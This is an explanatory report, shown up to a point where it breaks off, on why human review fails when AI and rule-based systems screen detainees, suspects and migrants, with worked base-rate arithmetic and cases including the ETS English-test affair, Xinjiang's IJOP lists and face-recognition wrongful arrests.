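# How human supervision fails when AI systems screen detainees or suspects

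## What AI screening does and where a person is meant to check it

AI screening of detainees and suspects is the use of automated systems to sort large numbers of people so that an authority can decide whom to stop, question, detain or release. Police forces, immigration services, prisons and armies use such systems or are considering them. Some pick out names from records. Others compare a face with stored photographs, estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or abscond, or translate an interview. Many triage cases, ranking them so that staff know which to open first. The agencies that run these systems usually say that a human makes the final decision, and that assurance is important because all of the systems make mistakes.

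In this report, a flag is the system output that marks a person for action. The reviewer is the official who must check a flag, match or recommendation before it takes effect, and an override is a reviewer's decision to depart from it. A false positive is a flag on the wrong person, and a false negative is a failure to flag someone the system should have found. The base rate is the share of people screened who are what the system looks for. When it is very low, even an accurate system can produce more false positives than correct flags.

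Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that this bias is most likely when a system works well. Reviewers can then quite rationally attend to something else, and they become careless after a long run without trouble.

These tools are in daily use. In January 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a list of more than 200 active AI uses, nearly 37% more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the branch that arrests and deports people, had added 25 of them. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that DHS classed 35 of the law-enforcement entries as "high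 impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

### From a database flag to a release hearing

The tools in this sequence belong to different agencies, mostly in the United States and Britain, so no single person would encounter all of them. But the order of events is much the same everywhere, so this section follows one imaginary man through it.

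Screening begins with records, before any official has seen the person. The British Home Office uses a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which takes in what the department already holds about someone, including nationality, date of birth, details of earlier detention, and links to other people who have had dealings with the criminal justice system. It then recommends a next step, which may be detention or removal from the country. According to the Home Office's description, reproduced in a notice from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, each "business rule" includes or excludes certain conditions to arrive at a recommendation. A caseworker is supposed to check the result. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), an account of its complaint to the ICO, that caseworkers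 must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

ICE uses language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, for some of the same work. Commercial models sort incoming tips, and a Palantir tool pulls details from criminal records and warrants for the officers who carry out removals.

An agent then scans the man's face with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE agents have had since May 2025. The app compares a facial image or fingerprints with government records and returns information about the person it has matched. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records a leaked email in which ICE told its officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. The agent holding the phone is therefore the one who reviews the match, on the spot. FedScoop noted that when DHS published its January list, ICE had not yet set up a fail-safe against serious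 harm or a way for the person to contest the result.

When an officer stops someone because of a system's output, a later check cannot wholly undo the stop. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of suspects whom a system picks out and officers release after assessing the case. The check has worked in one sense, but the suspects may already have spent a night in a cell.

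If the officers keep him, someone has to choose between custody and release. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, introduced HART, a trained model that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but the EDPS writes that in practice they frequently followed the tool. It bases this on observers' accounts and gives no override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers depart from, so how strongly the tool influenced officers in Durham remains uncertain.

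ICE used the Hurricane Score to estimate, from one to five, the chance that a person living in the community during their case would abscond. Its inputs included the number of violations, the time spent in the monitoring programme and whether the person had a travel document. ICE officers weighed the score with other information. Fortune (2024) quoted an official as saying that the score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance". ICE used it from February 2019 and retired it in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (July 2026).

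The same July inventory shows that ICE has used a real-time translation tool since June 2025, a year before the public list described it as deployed. A policy specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the tool's uses include immigration interviews. The interviewing officer is the obvious person to check the translation, but an officer who needs one would have trouble noticing errors in it, as would the person being interviewed.

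Software can help run the building where a detainee is held. Hackett and Comninos, two detention specialists at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), wrote in November 2025 about systems that could manage the movement of detainees in wartime and so free guards for other duties, including combat. The remaining guards would have to supervise the system. Hackett and Comninos object that order in a place of detention depends on regular contact between guards and detainees, and that no algorithm should filter out a plea for medical help as background noise. Software might also review body-camera recordings for police supervisors. Workshop participants in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) suggested that people should sample the footage as well, though one concern was that supervisors lack the resources to do this properly.

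The last stage is release, where Louisiana uses a computerised system to score prisoners for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in April 2025 on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. He had a clean disciplinary record and a parole hearing two months away when prison officials wrote to say that he was no longer eligible, because the system had rated him a moderate risk. According to ProPublica, Louisiana is the only state that uses such scores to bar people from parole automatically. The parole board held 1,785 hearings in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office and 714 in his first two years. The fall reflects several changes to parole, not only the score.

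Britain has a milder version for migrants who wear GPS ankle tags while on immigration bail. Every quarter, a Home Office tool recommends either keeping the tag or moving the person to a device that is not fitted to the body, and an official may accept or reject the recommendation. A "harm score" sets the minimum time on the tag, and Privacy International argues that no human makes that part of the decision. The group also found signs of an unpublished policy that counts any loss of contact with a tag as a breach of bail. If that is right, a flat battery could become evidence of non-compliance at the next review, where the official would see the breach on record but not its cause.

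### "Only informs" a decision

DHS has given similar assurances about AI tools other than the Hurricane Score. In January 2026 it exempted 46 AI uses from its stricter safeguards because officials had judged that they were not high-impact, although its rules presume that they are. FedScoop found that for most of these uses, the department's reason was that the tool plays a supporting role and is not the principal basis for any decision. The 46 include the Palantir tool that reads warrants, which DHS says outputs only address data.

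An agency with 200 systems has to set priorities, and a tool that tidies up addresses needs less oversight than one that decides who goes to jail. But a description of the software cannot show whether its output is the principal basis for a decision, because that depends on how reviewers use it. The EDPS, by contrast, says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume that the system is acting on its own and supervise it accordingly. That seems the safer presumption for detention, at least until an agency can show how often its reviewers disagree with the system.

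The reviewer's basic task is much the same whatever the type of software. IPIC applies fixed rules that somebody wrote down, HART and the face-matching app are trained models that derive their patterns from data, and the tip-sorting system uses language models. In each case, an official with limited time receives the system's conclusion and must decide whether to believe it, so for the reviewer it is sensible that the EDPS deliberately treats rule-based and AI-based systems together. A fixed rule ought to be easier to question because a person can read it, but not if the agency keeps it secret. The Home Office refused to give Privacy International specific details of IPIC on the ground that migrants would use them to game the system. Language models can write a fluent summary containing things that the original document does not, so the reviewer also has to go back to the document.

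### Approval, watching and later review

People who write about oversight often describe the human as "in", "on" or "over" the loop, terms that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. A person in the loop approves an action before it happens, a person on the loop watches and can stop it, and a person over the loop reviews it afterwards.

Approval before the act means nothing happens to the man until a named person agrees. The IPIC caseworker and the Durham custody officer both have this job. Prior approval is the only one of the three checks that can prevent a wrongful detention altogether, but it also takes the most reviewer time because someone must review every case.

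When a person watches an AI system, the system carries on unless they intervene. A guard who monitors the automated movement of detainees would have this role. One person can supervise much more this way, but has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong and then act quickly when something does.

Review after a decision includes individual appeals and audits of many decisions together. Audits can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a tool's errors falling mostly on one nationality. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight and argue that effective oversight often needs it alongside real-time correction and a separate layer for legal compliance. But an audit that finds a fault months later comes too late to help people the police have already held.

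The European supervisor considers real-time supervision the most consequential because the output has not yet taken effect. In its later checklist, EDPS (2026), it calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight as the risk to people's rights increases. Loss of liberty must rank among the gravest of these risks, so one would expect a person to approve each action beforehand at every stage of the sequence above. The Louisiana score and the British harm score show that agencies do not always provide for this.

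### What a working check needs

Putting a person at the right point is not enough. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight reduces risk if and only if the person doing it meets four conditions.

The first is causal power, the ability to change the outcome. Louisiana's parole board lacks it, because the score would have kept Calvin Alexander from a hearing even if every member had thought him harmless. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

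The supervisor also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it. According to MeriTalk, DHS has stated that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind Mobile Fortify. Someone else may have tested them, but the agent in the street has no figure from his own agency for how often a match is wrong, and it is hard to see how he could know when to distrust one.

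Self-control means being in a fit state to choose an action and carry it through. A guard watching a wall of uneventful screens at the end of a double shift may have all the authority and information needed to act and still miss the one event that calls for action. Sterz and colleagues make the same point about a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, and they blame the job if it is so dull that anyone's attention would wander.

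The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer must want to prevent harm. Reviewers can fail this condition without wishing anyone ill. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS reports that many approved them without proper review, under policies and targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

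The EDPS's version of the list replaces self-control with "agency", which makes it clearer that a reviewer can be alert and authorised to override a system but not free to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres had formal authority to override a profiling algorithm, yet some local managers discouraged them from using it or forbade it. IPIC may discourage overrides in a similar but milder way. According to Privacy International, IPIC's caseworkers have to justify their decisions only when they reject the system's output. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand because they fear they could not justify changing it.

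The four conditions come from conceptual argument, not experiment. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much knowledge or power is enough. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a particular check failed. On this account, the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an agency that withholds one of them and then blames the reviewer when things go wrong is blaming someone who was never in control. Gaube and colleagues call this arrangement an illusion of human control.

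### Error and abuse

Two kinds of harm can follow when the check fails. The first is error, when the authority holds the wrong person or holds the right person for longer than the facts justify. This usually starts with a false positive, which a reviewer with enough time and independence can in principle catch by looking at the evidence.

The other is abuse, the mistreatment of a person in custody. A more accurate match or score doesn't protect against it, because staff can abuse someone the system identified correctly. The supervisor now has to check how staff are treating the detainee rather than whether a flag is true, and the official closest to the detainee may be the abuser. The fourth condition then fails in its worst form, because a person with ill intent can use an oversight post to make things worse.

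The two harms sometimes occur together. Hackett and Comninos describe a detainee who faces a double black box, in which the detaining authority cannot fully explain the system's recommendation and withholds part of what it does know on grounds of military secrecy. He cannot contest a mistake if nobody tells him what it is. They also note that not knowing why one is detained is a recognised source of acute psychological stress, and telling detainees the reasons may be part of the duty to treat them humanely.

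## Flagging more people than reviewers can check

### How often a flag is right

The official who opens a flagged case rarely knows how likely the flag is to be correct. This likelihood is called the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are real targets. Calculating it requires the base rate, the system's sensitivity (the share of real targets it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of everyone else it flags).

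Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. If an agency screens N people, N × b of them are real targets, and the system flags N × b × s of those. The other N × (1 − b) people are not targets, and the system flags N × (1 − b) × f of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

positive predictive value = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose the agency screens 100,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets. Its system catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 95 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the flags are right. Yet the system sorts almost 99% of the 100,000 people correctly, and a supplier could honestly advertise it as 99% accurate. An official who has heard that figure will probably trust a flag far more than they should. For even half the flags to be right, the false-positive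 rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

The base rate matters as much as the software. Here is the same system at work on four different populations:

| Real targets among 100,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Review time at 20 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% | 365 hours |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% | 647 hours |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% | 3,467 hours |
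| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% | 16,000 hours |

When targets are common, a flag is good evidence, but reviewers have many more flags to check. An agency seldom knows how common targets are, because it wanted the system in order to find them.

### What a review costs

In the first row, reviewers have 1,094 flags to check. At 20 minutes each, that takes 365 hours, or about nine weeks for one person working full time. At one minute each, it takes 18 hours, or a little over two working days. In 20 minutes a reviewer might be able to open the original record, compare dates and addresses and phone someone, while one minute gives them time to read the flag and agree with it.

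If hurried reviewers reject only a tenth of the false flags, they release about 100 people and wrongly hold 899. Assuming they also hold all 95 real targets, fewer than 10% of the people in custody are real targets, barely more than with no review. Reviewers who reject nine in ten false flags would still wrongly hold about 100 people, slightly more than the number of real targets.

Delay does harm too. Three full-time reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each case get through 360 cases a week, so the last of the 1,094 people waits about three weeks. If the agency detains people before reviewing their cases, an innocent person near the end of the queue spends that time in detention. To shorten the wait, the agency could hire more reviewers, or set the system to flag fewer people and accept that it will miss more targets. It could also cut the time per case, which takes no extra money and is hard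 for outsiders to notice.

### The English-test affair in Britain

In February 2014 the BBC's Panorama programme showed organised cheating at two centres where foreign students sat the English tests they needed for visas. Stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates, and invigilators read out the multiple-choice answers. The tests belonged to Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit. The Home Office suspended ETS's tests and had ETS check every result since 2011. The fullest account of what followed is *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

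ETS had recordings of 66,471 tests, 58,458 of them taken in the UK. It used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice on tests taken under different names, and the software flagged 88% of all the tests. Two trained listeners in the United States then checked each flagged case separately. They agreed with the software in 33,735 cases and had at least some doubt in the other 24,729, or 42%. ETS then reclassified some results based on the overall pattern at each test centre, but the Home Office could not say how many. ETS finally marked 58% of the UK tests "invalid", meaning it saw clear evidence of cheating, and 39% "questionable". It cleared 2,222.

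These listeners used their judgement and rejected two flags in five, so automation bias alone cannot explain what went wrong. But their doubts seldom cleared anyone. Most doubtful UK results became "questionable", a label that ETS also applied to tests from centres with many invalid results. Students with a questionable result kept their existing visas but had to take a new test and attend an interview to extend them.

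ETS began with 19 assessors experienced in voice comparison and later added around 70 staff, who attended a training event and were paired with an experienced "buddy". Hearing every flagged case twice would take about 117,000 hearings, or some 1,300 per person if everyone shared the work equally. At 20 minutes a hearing, each person would need eleven weeks of full-time listening; at one minute, about three days. The National Audit Office describes the work as intensive but doesn't say how long assessors spent on each recording.

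The two listeners worked independently of each other, but both knew that the software had found a match, because their task was to confirm or reject it. ETS had never used voice recognition on this test, and it ran no pilot. It also had no control group of recordings from candidates known to have sat their own tests, so nobody could measure how often the software and the listeners were both wrong.

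The Home Office, which decided whether to cancel visas, was supposed to be a further check. In June 2014 it sent five civil servants to the United States to learn about the method and listen to a small number of recordings, but none of them had expertise in voice recognition. For two years the department cancelled the visas of people with invalid results without asking an independent expert whether the method worked. It analysed the marks at each centre and removed duplicate entries, but it lacked the access it needed to check ETS's judgements. The National Audit Office found no evidence that it had actively looked for innocent people among those ETS had marked as cheats.

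Some of the records gave reason to check further. About 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored below the level needed to study in Britain, which is odd if fluent stand-ins had taken the tests for them. ETS had listed some 6,000 people as UK nationals, but the Home Office could not confirm that any of them were British citizens. One student said he had taken his test in London, but the department wrote that he had been in Leicester that day. He had bank transactions to show he was in London. Officials told him this proved nothing, because a stand-in could still have sat the test for him.

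#### How many results were wrong

Experts disagreed about the error rate. In a 2015 report commissioned by the National Union of Students, one expert suggested that the software could have misclassified between 1% and 20% of recordings, and that human checks were typically wrong up to 30% of the time. A second expert, instructed by the Home Office in 2016, put the share of people wrongly identified at well below 1%. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on a similar ETS test and reasoned that the listeners must have removed most of those errors, because they had rejected 42% of the matches. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and neither heard many recordings.

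The 42% figure supports the second expert only if the listeners were very cautious and threw out many correct matches along with the wrong ones, leaving few innocent people among those still flagged. If most of the rejected matches were wrong, the software had made far more errors than the pilot suggested, and the 2% starting point was too low. A control group could have shown which explanation was right.

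The courts changed their view of the evidence as more of it arrived. Two students won their cases in the Upper Tribunal's *SM and Qadir* (2016), where the judges found "multiple frailties" in the Home Office's general evidence. In 2019 a parliamentary group called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe", according to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022), an article from an immigration-law information service. In that new decision, *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal judges instead held that the Home Office's evidence was "amply sufficient" to prove cheating on the balance of probabilities unless the student could answer it. One expert estimated false positives at 1%. Another estimated them at about 3%, choosing the higher figure largely because he lacked information he would have liked to see.

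Much of the tribunal's reasoning is about the base rate, although the judges do not use the term. They wrote that, without any background, a court would need "a lot of persuading" that managers of officially approved colleges had helped students to cheat. Criminal trials had since shown that some centres did little besides helping students cheat. In the tribunal's view, a judge should therefore start from the fact that thousands of people cheated and ask whether this student was one of them. The tribunal had moved from the top row of the table above towards the bottom one, where software of the same quality gives far more reliable flags.

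That reasoning is sound, but its strength depends on how common fraud was at the student's test centre. Both appellants had certificates from centres whose managers were later convicted of conspiracy, so the background evidence was about as strong as it could be. The National Audit Office counted 26 UK centres where more than 60% of tests were invalid, but the rate was much lower at others. The same voice match deserves less trust at a centre with little fraud. The tribunal accepted that general evidence cannot prove an individual case unless the fraud was universal.

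A correct voice match may also not show that the candidate cheated. Bernita Basnet, a witness at a criminal trial, spoke good English and had gone to a London college to take the test herself. A woman sat down next to her and insisted on doing it for her, despite her protests. Software could have correctly identified that woman's voice on the recording, but the match would not have shown that Basnet was dishonest.

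The Upper Tribunal again found for the Home Office in *Varkey & Joseph* (2024). The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions* quote the judges as being in no doubt that cheating had been widespread. Legally, the general evidence is now good enough to require an answer from the student, but a fair number of results could still be wrong. If 1% of the almost 34,000 invalid UK results were wrong, there would be about 340 mistakes, and at 3% there would be about 1,000.

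#### What happened to the students

The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results, told them to leave the country immediately and did not let them retake the test. It also detained some of them. According to the National Audit Office, at least 11,356 people with an invalid or questionable result had left by the end of March 2019. Of these, the Home Office had removed 2,468, and about 7,200 had left voluntarily, some perhaps for unrelated reasons. Border officers had refused entry to another 391.

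Students had won about 3,700 appeals by then, roughly 40% of those that the courts had decided. Most appeals were on human rights grounds, and a student could win by having a British child, so not every win was a false positive. The Home Office examined the reasons only for the first 385 appeals that it lost. In 17% of them the student had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the department had failed to prove cheating. It stopped this analysis, its best source of information about its own mistakes, in 2016. After the 2022 ruling it told Parliament that it saw no need for a major change of approach, in an answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament.

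### Xinjiang's weekly lists

Officials in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live, had much less room to express doubt than the reviewers in the English-test affair. In 2017 police there were working from lists produced by the Integrated Joint Operation Platform, a surveillance system that collects data on residents and flags people as suspicious. ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, later obtained secret bulletins about the platform. ICIJ reports that the data came from checkpoints, cameras with face recognition, phone spyware and parcel deliveries. Praying daily, travelling abroad or often using the back door of one's home could attract attention. The non-governmental group Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that police used with the platform, but how the platform drew up its lists remained unknown, so it may have used fixed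 rules, trained models or both.

*China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), an English version of one of the leaked documents, describes a search of everyone who had used a file-sharing app called Kuai Ya since July 2016. The search covered 1,869,310 Uyghur users and found 3,925 "unauthorized imams" among them, about 0.2%. Even if one accepts the state's view that an unlicensed imam is a threat, using the app is almost no evidence of being one.

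The Xinjiang Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives the clearest figures for a single week. Between 19 and 25 June 2017 the platform sent four prefectures in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious, about 3,500 a day. Local officials were to visit households, verify the names and report what they had done. By the end of the week they had sent 15,683 people to "education and training", which ICIJ identifies as the internment camps, detained another 706 as criminal suspects and put 2,096 under surveillance. They were "temporarily unable" to detain another 5,508.

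The bulletin has no category for people officials checked and cleared. Its four outcomes add up to 23,993, which leaves 419 names unexplained. Even if all 419 were cleared, the reviewers rejected fewer than 2% of the flags. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that the authorities considered almost everyone on the list fit for detention. The 5,508 people still at liberty do not count against that conclusion, because the problems the Command lists are mostly practical, such as people who had moved away, phones registered under false names, and dead people whose documents were still in use.

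Positive predictive value has little meaning when a state treats prayer or foreign travel as grounds for suspicion and then detains people because they are suspicious. Calculating it requires knowing which flags were wrong, and in such a system no finding about the person counts as an error.

#### How checking became detention

The officials who knocked on doors had orders that worked against release. One of these orders, the Xinjiang Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), tells officials to check people from Xinjiang with links abroad one by one. Those who were in China, had kept their citizenship and could not be ruled out as terrorism suspects were to go into "concentrated education and training" first and be examined there. A reviewer therefore had to rule out suspicion of terrorism to release someone. Lack of time made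 detention more likely, because an unfinished check had ruled nothing out.

Another set of orders treated unresolved names as a failure by local officials. In bulletin 14, the Command complained of "mediocre handling" and described people who were hard to check as "risks within risks". Local leaders were to supervise the feedback personally and report the measures taken against each problematic person in their area. Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, added a handwritten note telling prefecture party secretaries and police chiefs to intensify the examinations and report back. An official who detained a harmless farmer was doing what his superiors wanted, and he would have to explain himself if he let the farmer go and something happened later.

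The Command allowed for flags that did not lead to detention, at least for people with some standing. If officials found no problem with a public employee, the employee could clear the matter up with their employer and sign a guarantee. Students were to receive "criticism and education guidance", with further action if officials found a problem.

ICIJ also mentions later reports that police in some southern villages had orders to round up nearly 40% of the adults. Such a quota removes any purpose review had left, because officials must replace anyone they release. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the platform substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement and "infantilizes" the people who carry out its instructions. The bulletins suggest, though, that thousands of people may have exercised judgement that week in June about how to deal with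 suspects, but had little power to clear them.

The Chinese government rejects this account. In 2019 its London embassy called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational centres for preventing terrorism. It also said that trainees had full personal freedom and could go home regularly, and that the region had seen no terrorist incident for three years. Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that the papers matched the official templates in every respect. The bulletin's instructions to detain people who could not be ruled out as suspects are hard to reconcile with voluntary training.

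### Matching names in the United States

Screening on this scale does not require anything most people would call AI. In 2025 the US government checked foreign students against a crime database. A computer compared one set of records with another, and no trained model predicted what a student might do. Reviewers still face the same problem. A match may belong to someone else with a similar name, or it may identify the right student but refer to an old arrest that never led to a charge. To tell which, someone has to find and read the underlying record, which takes far longer than the computer took to produce the match.

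American visa officials had used a more orderly form of matching for years. *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019), a legal analysis of US immigration screening, briefly describes PATRIOT, a rules-based system that compared each visa applicant with government databases. It returned a red result if it found derogatory information and a green one if it did not. An officer from Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, always reviewed the result before passing it to the consular official who made the final decision. Two people therefore handled each result before it affected the applicant, who was normally not in custody while waiting.

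ICE had wanted to monitor immigrants continuously with machine learning, but DHS dropped the plan in May 2018, saying the technology did not yet exist. Instead, it gave a contractor $113 million to provide 180 analysts who would examine the social media activity of people DHS had already picked out. As Sharma notes, the department's inspector general had found in 2017 that earlier social media screening was largely unsuccessful. In some of the pilots, staff could not be confident that an account belonged to the applicant. Adding analysts can shorten a queue, but it does little to help when they don't know whose account they are reviewing.

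Israeli forces have also reportedly used face recognition to screen Palestinians in Gaza. A reviewer checking faces in a moving crowd would have less time than a visa officer and perhaps no file to consult. If only a few of the people who pass are on a wanted list, the calculation in the table's first row applies, and a soldier who detains everyone the system flags will mostly detain people who are not on the list.

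### When more time would help

Some reviewers would reject a wrong flag, and their agency would let them, but they have too little time to examine it properly. In the worked example, increasing the time per case from one minute to 20 gives such reviewers a real chance to release some of the 899 people. They also need information to check the flag against. Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that an effective human check in asylum cases depends partly on what information is available from outside the AI system. The ETS listeners had authority to doubt a match, but they and the Home Office lacked a set of recordings against which to test their judgement, and longer listening would not have supplied it.

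Other reviewers have superiors who want more detentions. Chatham House cites political pressure on asylum officials as a reason not to depend on a human in the loop. Its example is an ICE risk tool that, according to researchers, officials altered until it effectively could no longer recommend release. A reviewer under that kind of pressure may uphold a flag despite seeing that it is wrong.

An agency can find out which problem it has by giving some reviewers more time and comparing their decisions with those of the rest. If the reviewers with more time reject more false flags, the workload was at least part of the problem. If they don't, the agency should look at whether they had better evidence to consult and what happens to reviewers who let people go. Officials in Xinjiang, for example, would still have had to report what measures they had taken against each person, even with an extra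 20 minutes per name.

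## Checking a face match before an arrest

Police in the United States and Britain have used face recognition to arrest people who were a hundred miles or more from the crime. Overwork might explain errors in sorting long lists of names, but it does not explain these arrests, since detectives investigating a bank fraud may have a single match and weeks to check it. Several people usually looked at the match before the arrest, but they all considered only how much one face resembled another.

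### From a still image to an arrest

The procedure usually starts with a still from a security camera. An officer or analyst runs it through software that measures the face, scores its similarity to every photograph in a database, and lists the highest-scoring photographs in order. British police run about 25,000 such searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Booth in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Clearview AI, an American company that sells to police, has a database of billions of photographs taken from the internet.

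A score of 93% measures how alike the faces in two photographs are, not the chance that they belong to the same person. If the culprit is not in the database, someone else in it will still be the closest match. Operators can set many systems to return only faces above a chosen score, which shortens the list, but everyone on it is there because they look like the culprit.

An examiner then compares the candidates with the still and picks one or rejects them all. A check is independent only if the checker does not know the result being tested, but the examiner knows that the software selected these faces. The detective in charge may compare the photographs again, perhaps adding a driving licence or pictures from social media, but by then knows whom the examiner chose.

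If someone saw the crime, police may show them a photo line-up, with the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people who are not suspects. This can be a weak check on the face match, even if the witness knows nothing about the software. The software chose the suspect from a huge database for resembling the culprit, and the fillers may look much less like him. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argue that witnesses naturally pick the closest face. They count at least seven people whom US police wrongly arrested after line-ups tainted in this way.

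The detective next applies for an arrest warrant. A judge reads the detective's account, which may present the match, the examiner's opinion and the witness's choice as three separate pieces of evidence, although all rest on one resemblance. In Britain officers can often skip this step, because they can arrest on reasonable suspicion without a warrant.

The officers who make the arrest check only that they have the person named in the warrant. Guards at a military base in Oklahoma correctly identified Kimberlee Williams when they detained her in June 2021, but the Maryland warrants had named her by mistake.

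### Two checks that count as one

Suppose an examiner wrongly accepts an innocent lookalike 30% of the time, and so does a witness at a line-up. (All figures in this example are invented.) If their mistakes are independent, both accept the lookalike 9% of the time (30% of 30%). But if whatever fools the examiner always fools the witness too, both accept the lookalike 30% of the time, and the line-up adds no protection.

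Real cases probably fall between these extremes. The chance that both accept an innocent person is the chance that the examiner does, multiplied by the chance that the witness accepts an innocent person whom the examiner has accepted. If that second figure is 80%, 24 innocent lookalikes in every 100 pass both checks. Showing the photographs to a third or fourth person would remove few of the 24, because they are the lookalikes who most resemble the culprit.

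The strength of line-up evidence therefore depends on how police found the suspect. Suppose one person in 10,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness. If police suspect a man because his name is on a forged cheque, he is very unlikely to be a lookalike by chance, so a witness who picks him out adds strong evidence. But a database of 19 million different people would contain about 1,900 lookalikes, and the software is built to find them. Because a witness would pick out either the culprit or a lookalike, police cannot tell from that choice which one the software has found.

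A second examiner who didn't know which face the software chose would make a more independent check, but the resemblance between the two faces could still mislead them.

### How well people reject lookalikes

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested staff at the Australian Passport Office, who use face recognition software to catch people applying under false names. The researchers ran real passport photographs through a commercial system, which chose the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say he or she was not there.

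Passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Students in an earlier experiment did no better, even with unlimited time. Seven specialist examiners reached 69.1%, mainly because they chose the wrong face less often, the error that can put an innocent person in jail. Years of employment made no difference, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. White and colleagues therefore recommend testing people before giving them this work.

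In an older experiment with line-ups of ten faces, participants made errors about 30% of the time. The Australian photographs were often taken years apart, which makes it harder to recognise an applicant who is on the list but cannot explain why people did so badly when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues suggest that software searching millions of photographs finds more confusing lookalikes than researchers could find in much smaller collections. They also found, without setting out to test it, that participants were slightly more accurate with non-white faces than with white ones. One possible reason is that about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white lookalikes to choose from.

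The study is old, and the applicant appeared in half of its lists, far more often than a real fraudster would. Software has since become much better at finding the right person when that person is in the database. If the person isn't in it, better software presumably finds a closer lookalike, so the examiner's job may not have become easier.

Other experiments tested how seeing an earlier decision affects people's own judgement. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin analysed the answers of 343 volunteers who judged 12 pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly the decision of a computer or another person. When the two faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly called them the same 25% of the time if the label read "same person", 17% if it read "different people" and 19% if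 there was no label.

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but did not measurably change how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore do little good. The labels had the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement than distrusted computers'. A detective who hears that a colleague has recognised a suspect may be as easily swayed as one who sees the software's result.

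The six-percentage-point difference between a "same" label and no label is modest, but the labels were right only half the time, and the volunteers had no earlier experience of the source being reliable. Officers who have seen the software solve cases might follow it more readily. The software's influence also seems to grow as images get worse. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied on the algorithm more when masks covered the faces. A blurred still from a bank camera might have the same effect.

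### Angela Lipps and the wrong photograph

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI, which matched it to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo passed this result to Fargo's detectives. Their chief later said they "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also sent in the surveillance photographs (Sottile, 2026, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*).

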